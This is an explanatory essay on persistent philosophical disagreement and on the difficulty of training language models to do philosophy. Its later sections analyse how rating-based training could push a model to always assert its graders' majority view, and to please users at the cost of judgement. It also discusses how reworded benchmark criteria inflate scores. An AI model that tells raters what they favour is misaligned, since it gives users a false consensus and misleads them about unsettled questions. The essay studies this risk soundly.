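Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad feels that both options are open. When they look at the decision from outside, as one event among others, it seems to result from their brain, upbringing and circumstances. Both standpoints are difficult to give up, because we cannot make a decision without the subjective one and we use the objective one to correct our mistakes.

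The same conflict appears in other big questions. A person in pain has a feeling, but an outside observer finds only activity in nerves. In ethics, parents care far more about their own child than about a stranger's, though they can see that neither child matters more from an objective standpoint. Nagel's idea also suggests why science is different. According to Dietrich, scientists work only from the objective standpoint, even when they study consciousness, so they do not have to reconcile it with the subjective one.

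Dietrich takes Nagel to believe that the subjective and objective answers are equally true. If so, any conscious being with human intelligence would face the same problems, contrary to what McGinn thinks. But Nagel himself was more tentative about free will. He wrote that he changed his mind every time he thought about it, and that nobody had yet described anything that might be a solution.

The 2009 survey suggests that this conflict is not the general cause of disagreement, because philosophers were also divided on questions that do not involve it. Among respondents, 39 per cent said that abstract objects such as numbers exist and 38 per cent said that they do not. The agreement score for this question is practically zero, compared with 0.30 for free will, although the existence of numbers has little to do with how things seem from inside anyone's life. Philosophers also disagreed about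 whether the meaning of a proper name is just the thing it names (34 per cent) or includes some way of thinking about that thing (29 per cent). Nagel's conflict may still help to explain the disputes about free will and the mind.

Dietrich recognises this problem and illustrates it with an example from Kripke. Philosophers used to say that your desk is made of wood but might have been made of ice. Kripke asked them to consider *this very desk*. He argued that a desk made of ice would have been a different desk, so this one could not have been made of ice. According to Dietrich, Kripke persuaded people by changing their point of view, from the desk as something that fits the description "my desk" to the desk itself. Neither point of view is more subjective than the other.

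Dietrich therefore drops Nagel's restriction to two standpoints. He claims that every philosophical question has conflicting but equally plausible answers from different points of view.

This version covers every case but explains very little, because we can describe any disagreement, including the one between Ptolemy and Copernicus, as a clash between points of view. Dietrich replies that the points of view relevant to science belong to a single family and cooperate in the long run. But he admits that this family is hard to define, and without a definition he has not explained how philosophy differs from science.

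He also gives little support for the claim that the conflicting answers are equally plausible. Philosophers keep defending them, but that might be because they cannot check their answers, even if one is much better supported. Dietrich's own example counts somewhat against him, since Kripke's argument persuaded most of his colleagues, at least for a while.

Dietrich accepts that his explanation is itself philosophy, so he expects it to convince hardly anyone. He even says that nobody will ever know the truth about why philosophy does not progress. His position is consistent, but it gives readers no reason to prefer his explanation to McGinn's or Nagel's.

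Nagel's diagnosis would be much less plausible if philosophers came to agree about free will while still feeling drawn to both standpoints. It is harder to find evidence against Dietrich's, because he can find a clash of viewpoints behind any dispute. But he does predict that no philosophical theory will ever be permanently accepted, so he would be wrong if philosophers accepted a positive answer to a big question and their successors kept accepting it for centuries.

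### No facts to agree on

Some questions may have no answer to find. *Anti-realism* about a field is the view that its questions have no answers that are true independently of what people think. Chalmers compares objective truth to a magnet that draws opinions together. Surveyors who measure a mountain by different methods get almost the same height, because the mountain's actual height affects all their results. No such fact draws people together when they disagree about whether coriander tastes good. If moral questions are more like the one about coriander, it is not surprising that philosophers agree so little about normative ethics.

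Chalmers thinks that only two of the explanations he reviews, anti-realism and distance from data, identify something distinctive about philosophical questions. He has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics and some questions in ontology. But anti-realism can explain disagreement only in the fields where it is true, and he believes that many philosophical questions have objective answers. It is hard to believe, for example, that there is no fact about whether a fish on a hook feels pain, or whether there is a god.

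Anti-realism about ethics also leaves the dispute about moral realism unexplained. In the 2009 survey, 56 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 28 per cent towards anti-realism. If the anti-realists are right, it is a fact that there are no objective moral truths, and opinion should converge on this fact as it does on others. It has not, since more philosophers favoured realism.

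An anti-realist could reply that this question has no objective answer either, and could say the same of every philosophical question. Chalmers finds such global anti-realism neither plausible nor attractive. It is also hard to state, because "philosophical questions have no objective answers" looks like an answer to a philosophical question.

The comparison with a magnet can mislead, because facts affect opinion only through evidence. There is a fact about how many people were in Rome on the day Julius Caesar died, but historians could disagree about the number forever. People can also agree where there is no independent fact. All drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road, though only convention makes that side correct. An anti-realist can similarly attribute the agreement that slavery is wrong to shared feelings and upbringing.

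We should expect lasting disagreement whether a question has no objective answer or has one that leaves no evidence. We therefore can't tell from the disagreement which is the case. Anyone who explains the disagreement by anti-realism needs a separate argument that there is no objective answer.

If societies that had never been in contact started from opposed moral views and argued their way to the same conclusions, that would count against anti-realism in ethics. An anti-realist could still attribute the agreement to human nature, just as people everywhere like sweet food without there being an objective fact that sugar tastes good. That reply would be less convincing if the conclusions went against what most people want. For questions about the mind, a reliable test of whether fish feel pain would show that there is a fact about it, since otherwise the test would have nothing to detect.

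## Do careers and incentives keep philosophers apart?

Most people who publish philosophy today do it for a living. They need publications to get hired and promoted, which may give them a reason to keep disagreeing regardless of the nature of their questions. This cause of disagreement would be easier to fix than a limit of the human mind or a conflict built into the questions, because universities and journals could change what they reward.

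### The rewards for disagreement

Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, points out that only original contributions count as worth publishing, and that simply agreeing with prominent philosophers is not an original contribution. If a young philosopher is completely convinced by an article defending compatibilism, hardly any journal would publish a paper from her that only said so. If she finds an objection, however, she has material for an article of her own. The first author can then publish a reply, and somebody else can publish a new version of compatibilism that avoids the objection.

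Later in a career, reputation matters too. Someone who has defended compatibilism for twenty years gets invitations because of it and has students who build on it, so they have a lot to lose by giving it up. They can keep defending it without being dishonest. Smith cites psychological research showing that people do not weigh evidence impartially on questions where they already have convictions. She thinks that the way philosophers work makes them especially prone to this bias, while other disciplines reduce it.

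But changing one's mind does not always hurt a philosopher's reputation. Frank Jackson became famous for an argument against physicalism and later announced that he had become a physicalist. His change of mind was original enough to publish, and he remained one of the most respected philosophers of mind.

Careers can also push philosophers towards agreement, sometimes for a generation. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* gives the example of Quine's attack on the idea that some sentences are true purely because of what they mean. The idea was unpopular for decades afterwards, and Chalmers thinks this was partly because of Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. By 2009, most of the philosophers surveyed accepted the idea.

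### Evidence and testimony

Space in the leading journals is scarce. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reports that *The Journal of Philosophy* received 403 papers in the first half of 2025. By 1 July the editors had rejected 192 without sending them to referees, and had accepted one. That makes the journal look more selective than it is, because the editors were still considering 108 papers and had asked nine authors to revise theirs. The figures for *Ethics*, which a commenter took from the journal's own report, are more useful because nearly all the decisions were final. Of 510 papers submitted in 2022, the editors accepted ten.

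These figures show that authors compete fiercely, but not that journals prefer papers that disagree with somebody. The evidence for that is mostly testimony, and it is mixed. One commenter on Daily Nous says that a trained philosopher can always find something to object to in a manuscript. Another doubts that a journal would accept Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* today, because its argument is too loose. In the discussion under *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), one referee reports looking for "the creative and the new", while another participant suspects that referees rely too much on their own view of whether the argument succeeds. If referees reject papers whose arguments don't persuade them, they may favour papers they already agree with.

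Historical evidence also suggests that editors have favoured some approaches over others. *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (Katzav and Vaesen 2017) examines peer review at the journal *Mind* when editorial policy changed under G. E. Moore and Gilbert Ryle. The abstract in Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* draws partly on the history of *Mind* to argue that peer review was, and still is, partisan about philosophical approach. Partisan editors would make one journal more uniform, but they could also keep rival schools from having to answer each other.

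Inconsistent refereeing also occurs in science, so it cannot explain why scientists agree more than philosophers do. Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray* (2025) reports that critics of peer review in science often complain that referees cannot agree about the quality of a manuscript. Wray does not think this discredits the system.

Citations provide more systematic evidence. Petrovich (2018), in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas*, classified the citations in 60 papers published in leading analytic journals between 1950 and 2009 by the purpose they served. He concluded that analytic philosophers began to accumulate knowledge after the Second World War, but without a corresponding rise in consensus. He suggests this is because the field broke up into sub-fields. Sixty papers is a small sample for six decades, and classifying citations by purpose doesn't establish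 why philosophers disagree.

There is even less evidence about changes of mind. The people who answered both PhilPapers surveys showed little net change in their views, but nobody asked them what would have changed their minds. In Chalmers's experience, he wins over many listeners when he argues that most of our beliefs would still be true if we had always lived in a computer simulation, as he does when he argues for the extended mind. He thinks this is because they had no firm commitment beforehand. That fits the idea that concern for reputation keeps people from changing their views, but people can be firmly committed to a view for reasons unrelated to their careers, as most are to the belief that they are conscious.

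### Divided labour without trust

Ross (2026), in *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, describes a different fault in how philosophy is organised. Over the past half-century, Ross says, academic philosophy has come to look like a science, with philosophers specialising and breaking big questions into smaller ones. Someone who suspects that consequences make acts right has to ask which consequences matter. If the answer is well-being, they must then ask what it consists of, whether something can be good for people who do not enjoy it, and how to measure the total value of different goods. Each question has its own literature, and together there are far more papers than one person could absorb.

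Dividing a question in this way makes sense if people can then use each other's answers. A chemist who needs a melting point looks it up, but a moral philosopher does not accept a claim about well-being just because a respected colleague published it. Suppose a big question breaks down into forty small ones that each take a year to work through. Forty people who trusted one another's answers could finish in a year and then put the answers together. If they all insisted on working through everything themselves, each would need forty years.

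Ross thinks the profession looks absurd because philosophers spend years on papers that few people read, that readers approach with suspicion, and that are very unlikely to help settle the questions that prompted them. Schliesser (2024), in *Synthetic Philosophy*, also argues that advanced specialisation creates political problems as well as problems for knowledge.

Some philosophers defend the distrust because they think people should work out the answers to philosophical questions for themselves. *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (2025) discusses Ernest Sosa's version of this idea, which centers on "firsthand intuitive insight", roughly the knowledge you gain by figuring something out rather than taking another person's word for it. But scientists also value insight, and they still rely on other people's work for facts such as melting points.

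A simpler reason for distrust is that the experts disagree. If you adopted a colleague's view of what makes acts right, your belief would depend on which colleague you had asked. On this account, distrust is at least partly an effect of disagreement, so it cannot be the original cause. It could still prolong disagreement, because people who do not use each other's small results will find it harder to reach a large one.

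Ross is more hopeful than his title suggests. He points out that philosophers do trust one another within research programmes, groups that share enough assumptions to build on each other's work. A social choice theorist, who studies methods of collective decision, can rely on a colleague's proof without repeating it. Philosophers who think that knowledge cannot be analysed into simpler parts can use one another's accounts of evidence or justification. Ross suggests that such a group might even learn the answer to a big question while the rest of the profession rejected it. He compares its members to a child lucky enough to attend a school that taught science rather than creationism. The child still learned science, even though there was a more religious school across the road.

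The comparison is fair as far as the child's knowledge goes. But outsiders can find out which school was right, because biologists have evidence that does not depend on having attended either one. Outsiders have no similar way to pick the right research programme in ethics. Ross concedes that most programmes are probably wrong, since they contradict one another. If five programmes give incompatible answers, at least four are mistaken, and a philosopher who joins one will probably spend a career developing a mistaken view. Ross replies that such work may still help successors find the truth, though he calls this a consolation prize.

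Trust within groups may also leave the groups further apart. Members who take their shared assumptions for granted can make rapid progress by their own standards without giving rivals a reason to join them. This would explain Petrovich's finding that work accumulated without a growing consensus.

### When disagreement helps

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community can do better if its members do not all follow the most promising approach. Suppose there are two methods for solving a problem and, if enough people work on each, the first has a 0.6 chance of success and the second has a 0.3 chance. If everyone chooses the first method, the chance of a solution is 0.6. If enough people try each method, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance of a solution rises to 0.72.

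Kitcher also argued that selfish motives can produce this division. Suppose there are a hundred researchers, and those whose method succeeds share one unit of credit equally. If they all use the better method, which has a 0.6 chance of success, each can expect 0.6 ÷ 100 = 0.006 units. If 33 switch to the other method, which has a 0.3 chance, each of them can expect about 0.3 ÷ 33 = 0.009 units, and so can each of the 67 who stayed. Researchers who want credit will therefore spread over both methods, even though they all agree which is better.

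This is a good defence of rewarding unusual work, but a weaker defence of philosophical disagreement. In Kitcher's example, people pursue different methods without disagreeing about each method's chance of success. A physicalist could spend ten years developing dualism to see whether it works, and remain a physicalist. The benefit also depends on people recognising a solution when someone finds it. The 0.72 is the chance that one group succeeds. If the other group cannot tell that the first has succeeded, both will carry on as before and the community will not have an answer.

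Refusing to follow leaders has another advantage, which Smith explains with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. If 100 of the 101 copied the other person, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time. Agreement within a profession is therefore more informative when the profession discourages copying, provided that its members are not disagreeing just to be different.

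The theorem also implies that if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Smith argues that philosophers' biased handling of evidence may well give them less than a 50 per cent chance of being right on many questions. She concludes that agreement among philosophers would not be even a preliminary reason to believe what they agreed on, and that we should measure their progress in other ways.

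### Should philosophers ever agree?

Kitcher argues for variety as a way of getting to the truth, after which people could presumably stop disagreeing. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, argues that on at least some philosophical questions, ideal progress would not end in agreement.

Helton imagines two communities, each with thousands of philosophers at a time and a tradition lasting centuries or millennia. In one, nearly everybody agrees on the central questions. They might all be compatibilists, for example, and argue only about which version is best. In the other, philosophers defend every position they can think of, and each generation overturns whatever the last had begun to accept. Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the first as a community of philosophers, although she does not claim that the agreement itself is what is wrong. The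 second might be ideal, for all we know.

She considers several ways to explain this reaction away. She has the same reaction when she supposes that the philosophers think freely, so it doesn't seem to depend on imagining that someone is forcing them to agree. It also may not be just a preference for what we are used to, since many philosophers are embarrassed by how much their profession disagrees and would like it to change. If the members regard their small disputes as central, she thinks they have lost sight of deeper questions. She accepts that a small or short-lived school could agree for good reasons, but she objects to a very large community that goes on agreeing for centuries.

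Someone might answer that the agreeing community could be ideal even though we can't imagine how. Helton replies that Leonardo da Vinci could sketch flying machines centuries before anyone could build one. If we can't picture even roughly how better versions of our methods would lead philosophers to agree, she thinks those methods are probably altogether wrong for the job. She calls this view *philosophical primitivism* because it would put us in something like a pre-scientific age. She finds it so unappealing that she prefers to give up the expectation of agreement.

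The argument depends heavily on the first reaction, which not everybody will share. Mathematicians have agreed for more than two thousand years that there are infinitely many primes, and nobody finds this suspicious, because they have a proof. If the imagined philosophers had something as good, their agreement might not seem suspicious either. Helton suggests that we find this hard to imagine because better methods have not brought philosophers together in the past. But we would also expect that record if philosophers lacked an agreed way to check their answers, so it does not show that an ideal community would stay divided.

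Primitivism may be unwelcome, but it could still be true. Comte could not imagine the method that later revealed what the stars are made of. Helton also mentions a neutral position, that agreement is neither a mark of ideal progress nor a defect.

Even if she is right about an ideal community, she has not explained why actual philosophers disagree. She notes that they resemble both of her communities. As Liam Kofi Bright pointed out to her, it is hard to find an academic philosopher who thinks we should abandon industry and large-scale technology, although the view is coherent and has something to be said for it. If philosophers were simply rewarded for originality, a few of them should have defended it by now.

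### Scientists and lens grinders

Rewards for novelty are not enough to prevent agreement, because scientists also need original results and they still come to agree. A physicist who refuted Einstein would become famous. In 2011 a team in Italy reported that particles called neutrinos had arrived from Switzerland about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team had strong professional reasons to want this to be true. Within months it found a badly connected cable in its timing system, and further measurements showed that the neutrinos were not faster than light.

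Chalmers lists some ways in which philosophy and science might differ as professions. Philosophers may be rewarded more for disagreeing than scientists are, tolerate more dissent, or learn to demand more before they accept a view. Funding and training also differ. These suggestions are plausible, but without a comparison of the two professions we don't know how large any of the differences are.

The 2009 PhilPapers survey also counts against reputation as the main cause. Respondents could not publish their answers as articles, and most of the 931 did not specialise in the philosophy of mind. Few had built a career on physicalism or dualism, yet they were still divided. Defenders of the career explanation could reply that these respondents had picked up their opinions from specialists whose reputations were at stake. That is possible, but it makes the explanation less direct.

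History is a harder test for the career explanation, because philosophers disagreed long before anyone could make a career out of journal articles. The journal *Mind* first appeared in 1876, almost a century after Kant complained about the endless controversies of metaphysics. In ancient Athens, the Stoics held that fate governs everything and that people are still responsible for what they do, while the Epicureans held that atoms sometimes swerve without a cause, which leaves room for freedom. Today's compatibilists and libertarians are divided in much the same way.

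The ancient schools competed for pupils and prestige, and in AD 176 the emperor Marcus Aurelius endowed teaching posts in Athens for four rival schools. Their disagreements therefore rule out journals and modern university careers as the origin of philosophical disagreement, but not every kind of reward. Spinoza is a better case, because no career depended on his rejecting Descartes's view that mind and body are two different substances. He made his living partly by grinding lenses, turned down a professorship at Heidelberg, and did not publish his main work, the *Ethics*, in his lifetime.

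Modern careers may nevertheless have made disagreement worse. To find out, we would need to know how divided philosophers were before the profession grew, but we have no surveys from that time. Petrovich's study begins in 1950, and even if consensus has not risen since then, that is not evidence that it fell.

Professional pressures may also do more harm where data are weak, as Chalmers suggests. Suppose, for example, that two researchers start with even odds on a claim. One has built a career on the claim and the other on denying it, and this makes each misjudge the odds by a factor of five in the direction that suits them.

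| What the evidence supports | Researcher who gains if the claim is true | Researcher who gains if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour | 5,000 to 1 (99.98%) | 200 to 1 (99.5%) |
| Odds of 2 to 1 in favour | 10 to 1 (91%) | 2 to 5 (29%) |

The bias is equally strong in both rows. When the evidence is strong, the two researchers agree for all practical purposes, as the neutrino team and its critics did. When it is weak, one is confident the claim is true and the other thinks it is probably false. This would explain how the same professional pressures could do little damage in physics and a great deal in philosophy.

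It also suggests how much reforming the profession could achieve. If universities and journals removed the bias completely, both researchers in the second row would give the claim a probability of 67 per cent, so they would agree without having settled the question.

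## Why is it hard to train an AI system to do philosophy well?

Philosophers have no way to check their answers, and better incentives would not give them one. Developers who want to train an AI system to do philosophy have the same problem. Some researchers still think it is important to try. Their reason, which Carlsmith gives in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

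The AI systems discussed here are language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can already discuss philosophy fluently. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog) rates their answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students. To improve a model, developers need a *training signal*, a score that distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. They can get it from existing text, ratings or automatic checks.

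### Text, ratings and checks

Training on text works by imitation. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers then adjust the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can write in almost any style, including that of a philosophy paper.

A model can learn from text only what people write. A model that perfectly predicted how philosophers answered the question about the mind in the 2009 PhilPapers survey would reproduce their split between physicalism and its rivals. It would get the best possible score for prediction whether or not the mind is physical. Imitation can also be convincing without being very good. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, reports that GPT-3, an early model, could write texts comparable to the philosopher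 Daniel Dennett's. Professional philosophers noticed differences, but the texts were more convincing to other readers.

To train a model on ratings, developers ask people which of two answers is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Models can also do the rating in place of people. Training on ratings can improve qualities that are hard to measure automatically, such as clarity, but it also reinforces whatever else the raters like. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, point out that a model's judgement may get worse if developers train it too aggressively to please users. They add that safety training could make a model worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which is an essential skill in philosophy.

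A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check of correctness. For example, a model might write a hundred solutions to a programming problem, and a computer runs each one against a set of tests. If three pass, developers adjust the model to make the reasoning behind those three more likely. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms. Such checks take little enough computation that developers can run them millions of times. They can also reward a solution that no human would have thought of, because the reward doesn't depend on human approval. Cooper and colleagues note that models that write out their reasoning before answering have made rapid progress on tasks of this kind.

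Philosophy has very few tasks with checkable answers. Cooper and colleagues define a *conceptual question* as one that has no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but on which we can make progress by debating arguments. Free will and consciousness are among their main examples. A proof checker could confirm that the zombie argument is valid, but it would also confirm that the physicalist's reversed version is valid. Developers who rewarded valid arguments would therefore reward both sides equally.

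Some parts of philosophical work can be checked. In the theory of voting, a program can test whether a set of conditions is consistent, but it can't test whether the conditions capture what we mean by a fair vote. Developers could also reward a model for correctly predicting how philosophers will answer a survey, but this would teach the model about philosophers' opinions, which it already learns about from text. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* identifies the main obstacle to automating philosophy as the lack of an account of it precise enough to let us judge whether an attempt succeeded.

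### How graders can create a false consensus

Ratings are the obvious substitute when we can't check a model's answers, but they can produce agreement that has nothing to do with the truth. Suppose philosophers grade a model's answers about free will, and each gives one point to an answer that states the grader's own view and zero to any other. If the graders are divided like the respondents to the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, 59 per cent are compatibilists, 14 per cent are libertarians, 12 per cent deny free will and 15 per cent hold some other view, which we treat as a single answer for simplicity.

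Let *c*, *l*, *d* and *o* be the probabilities with which the model gives these four answers. Its expected reward is then

0.59*c* + 0.14*l* + 0.12*d* + 0.15*o*

The four probabilities must add up to 1, so making compatibilism more likely always raises the reward.

| How the model answers | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always asserts compatibilism | 0.59 |
| Gives each answer as often as the graders hold it | 0.40 |
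| Gives each of the four answers equally often | 0.25 |
| Always asserts libertarianism | 0.14 |

The best policy is to assert compatibilism every time. In practice, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so training might stop short of this policy, but it would still push the model towards it.

If several companies trained their models in this way, all the models would be compatibilists. Their agreement would add no evidence for compatibilism beyond the graders' opinions, which we already had, because the models would have given the same answer if compatibilism were false. It would also hide the fact that 41 per cent of the graders disagreed. An observer might wrongly conclude that AI had settled a question that still divides philosophers.

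The choice of graders could also reverse the model's answer. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion who took the 2020 survey were theists, while most of the other respondents were atheists. Under the same scoring rule, a model trained on the specialists' grades would always assert that God exists, while one trained on the other respondents' grades would always deny it.

### Dai's comparison with badly drawn hands

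Wei Dai, whom the research organisation Forethought describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long argued that philosophy may be unusually hard to automate. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), he compares this difficulty to a notorious weakness of image generators, which could produce beautiful landscapes but drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs.

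Dai thinks philosophy is hard for AI systems to learn because good examples are scarce, philosophy makes up a small share of the training data, and a lot of text labeled "philosophy" is no help. Dai compares this to the difficulty image generators have with hands, which are hard to draw because they can take many poses, other objects often cover part of them, and they occupy only a small part of most pictures.

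But he expected developers to solve the problem with hands eventually. We understand the anatomy of a hand, anyone can see at a glance when a drawing is wrong, and developers can photograph more hands. By contrast, we have no good explicit account of how to do philosophy, we can't easily recognise success in it, and nobody can quickly produce thousands of new examples of excellent work.

Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, which fits his explanation. He also found that leading models still could not count fingers. When he showed four of them a picture with eight fingers, three answered ten and one answered twelve. The improvement in hands doesn't confirm the other half of the comparison, that philosophy will stay hard, because image generators might also have overcome a different obstacle.

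In the discussion of his post, one participant asked why models would not learn philosophy by default, from the existing literature and human ratings. The participant argued that people would notice if a model was bad at philosophy and would not trust it with important decisions. That seems right if the incompetence is obvious, but people would find it harder to notice that a persuasive model was wrong. The participant also thought that judging philosophy was no more pressing than other problems of evaluation, such as telling whether an economic policy that looks good really is. Dai answered that we can probably recover from a bad economic policy.

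Another participant distinguished two possibilities that the comparison leaves out. Good philosophy might already exist in large quantities, so that developers only have to find and sort it, or people might be unable to tell good philosophy from bad, in which case sorting will not help. Dai gives some weight to both.

### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

In an earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden mental state with what one learns, which affects how one does the other two in future. For example, someone who has read Gettier's paper will look for lucky true beliefs whenever they meet a new definition of knowledge. That person's later work shows the results of this habit but not how it formed.

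Dai thinks a model might learn to evaluate arguments fairly well. Developers could then search large numbers of possible arguments for those the model rates highest. He accepts that this could work, but he worries about leaving out the other two activities. He thinks there is too little data to teach a model how philosophers come up with ideas, and that nobody can observe the hidden state.

The search also makes small errors in evaluation more serious. Suppose ten of a million candidate arguments are excellent, and the model gives top marks to all ten. If it also mistakenly gives top marks to one in ten thousand of the others, about a hundred bad arguments will be top-rated too, and only about one in eleven of the top-rated arguments will be excellent.

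Dai's other comparison is with a theoretical machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The machine can go back and change what it has printed, and it may run forever, whereas an ordinary program prints its answer and stops. It counts as solving a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it again.

Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how this can happen. A machine could print "true", test the even numbers one after another, and change its answer to "false" if it found an exception. The answer it ends up with is certain to be correct. But as long as the machine shows "true", an observer cannot tell from the output whether the machine will later find an exception.

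Dai thinks philosophers might reach the right answer, or already have reached it, without any signal that they can stop debating. In mathematics a proof normally ends the debate, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of objections and replies after which the matter is closed.

If so, a model that imitates philosophers might match everything they have concluded so far and still end up with different answers, just as two of Schmidhuber's machines could print the same thing for a million steps and then diverge. One reader proposed building a series of better models and testing them on human reasoning they had not seen. Dai objected that there may be whole classes of philosophical problems nobody has thought of yet, so nobody would know to test for them.

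The picture assumes that philosophers would eventually stop changing their answers, which Dietrich would deny. It also makes training look harder than it may be. A training signal only has to favour a better attempt over a worse one, not identify the final answer, and philosophers can sometimes agree on which attempt is better while disagreeing about the conclusion.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the conclusion

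Cooper and colleagues base their dataset on this idea. They think it is easier to judge an argument than a conclusion, especially within a particular debate. A defender of utilitarianism can admit that its difficulties with infinite amounts of well-being are a reasonable objection. If the defender has limited the theory to finite cases, both sides can also agree that the objection is nearly irrelevant.

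The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Models wrote about half the critiques. Human raters scored each one from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including whether its claims were correct and whether it attacked something central, and then gave an overall score. One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

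1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

Premise 1 only reports what somebody believes, so it is a mistake to say that the argument fails because this premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave a critique that made this mistake overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a better critique, which was that premise 2 implies a moral claim, that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do.

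The raters agreed less about the details of a critique of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Four raters scored its strength between 0.55 and 0.94, but their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35. These are only two examples, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective. Raters who disagreed strongly discussed the case and could add a revised score, so some of the agreement came from discussion.

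To test models as judges, the researchers gave them pairs of critiques of the same text and compared their rankings with Emery Cooper's. A model's loss on a pair was zero if it ranked the two critiques in the same order as she did, and otherwise was the difference between her two scores. GPT-5, the best model tested, had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. Newer and larger models from the same company generally did better than older and smaller ones. But Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument a score of 0.9, praising its clarity and focus.

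This shows that the best models of 2025 often ranked arguments as one careful person did. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the next most active rater only 211, so the test shows less about whether philosophers in general would agree. Models may also have used stylistic clues, because the long critiques the researchers wrote were almost always strong and those by models were disproportionately weak.

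Even perfect grading of arguments might not lead to the right conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, a small bias among the graders could decide between them. Suppose graders find the best compatibilist and the best libertarian answers equally well argued, but each grader adds 0.1 points to an answer that reaches their own conclusion. With the graders of 2009, the compatibilist answer would get an average bonus of 0.059 and the libertarian answer 0.014. Training for the highest reward would again produce a model that always asserts compatibilism.

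### How philosophers' criteria affect the scores

It is easy to find only a few studies from 2025 and 2026 in which philosophers or models graded philosophy written by AI, and some of those measure something narrower than skill at philosophy. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them in legal reasoning. A model could do this well without being able to tell which theory is correct.

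In 2025 Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a larger test, this one of moral reasoning. It consists of moral dilemmas, each with a list of criteria written by professional philosophers for judging answers. Most of the criteria concern the quality of the analysis, such as whether it identifies the people affected. Another model decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Leading models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent, which looked like evidence that they reason poorly about ethics.

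Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that much of this shortfall came from the test. They asked models to write criteria for judging an answer, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Another 100 dilemmas were chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points that models had missed. Even on these, eleven models' lists had 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists.

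This counts against Dai's claim that models could hardly learn to propose arguments. But a long list of relevant considerations is easier to produce than a new idea like Gettier's. Zhu and Lazar also note that some of the extra points, such as general advice about how to reason, may not be moral considerations.

They then checked the philosophers' criteria against MoReBench's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for criteria that broke the rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria, and the score of every model tested rose sharply.

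| Model | Score with original criteria | Score with rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small model) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Mean of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than people had believed. The original scores were a poor reason for pessimism, especially since nobody had measured how well philosophers do on the same task. But the new wording makes the criteria more general and so easier to meet, which means we would expect higher scores whether or not the models reason well. With that wording, a small model scored within three points of the best one, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

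Rewording the criteria changed the average score by 18 points, more than the 12 points that originally separated the best and worst models. For training, the size of this change matters more than its direction, because a developer who used such scores as rewards would be training the model partly to satisfy a particular choice of words. The results also don't measure agreement between philosophers, because a model decided whether each answer met the criteria.

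### Letting each generation grade the next

Human graders may not be able to judge a model that reasons better than they do. Bentham's Bulldog suggests addressing this in stages. Philosophers would grade models on competence, and developers would use the grades to train models somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models would then grade the next generation, and so on.

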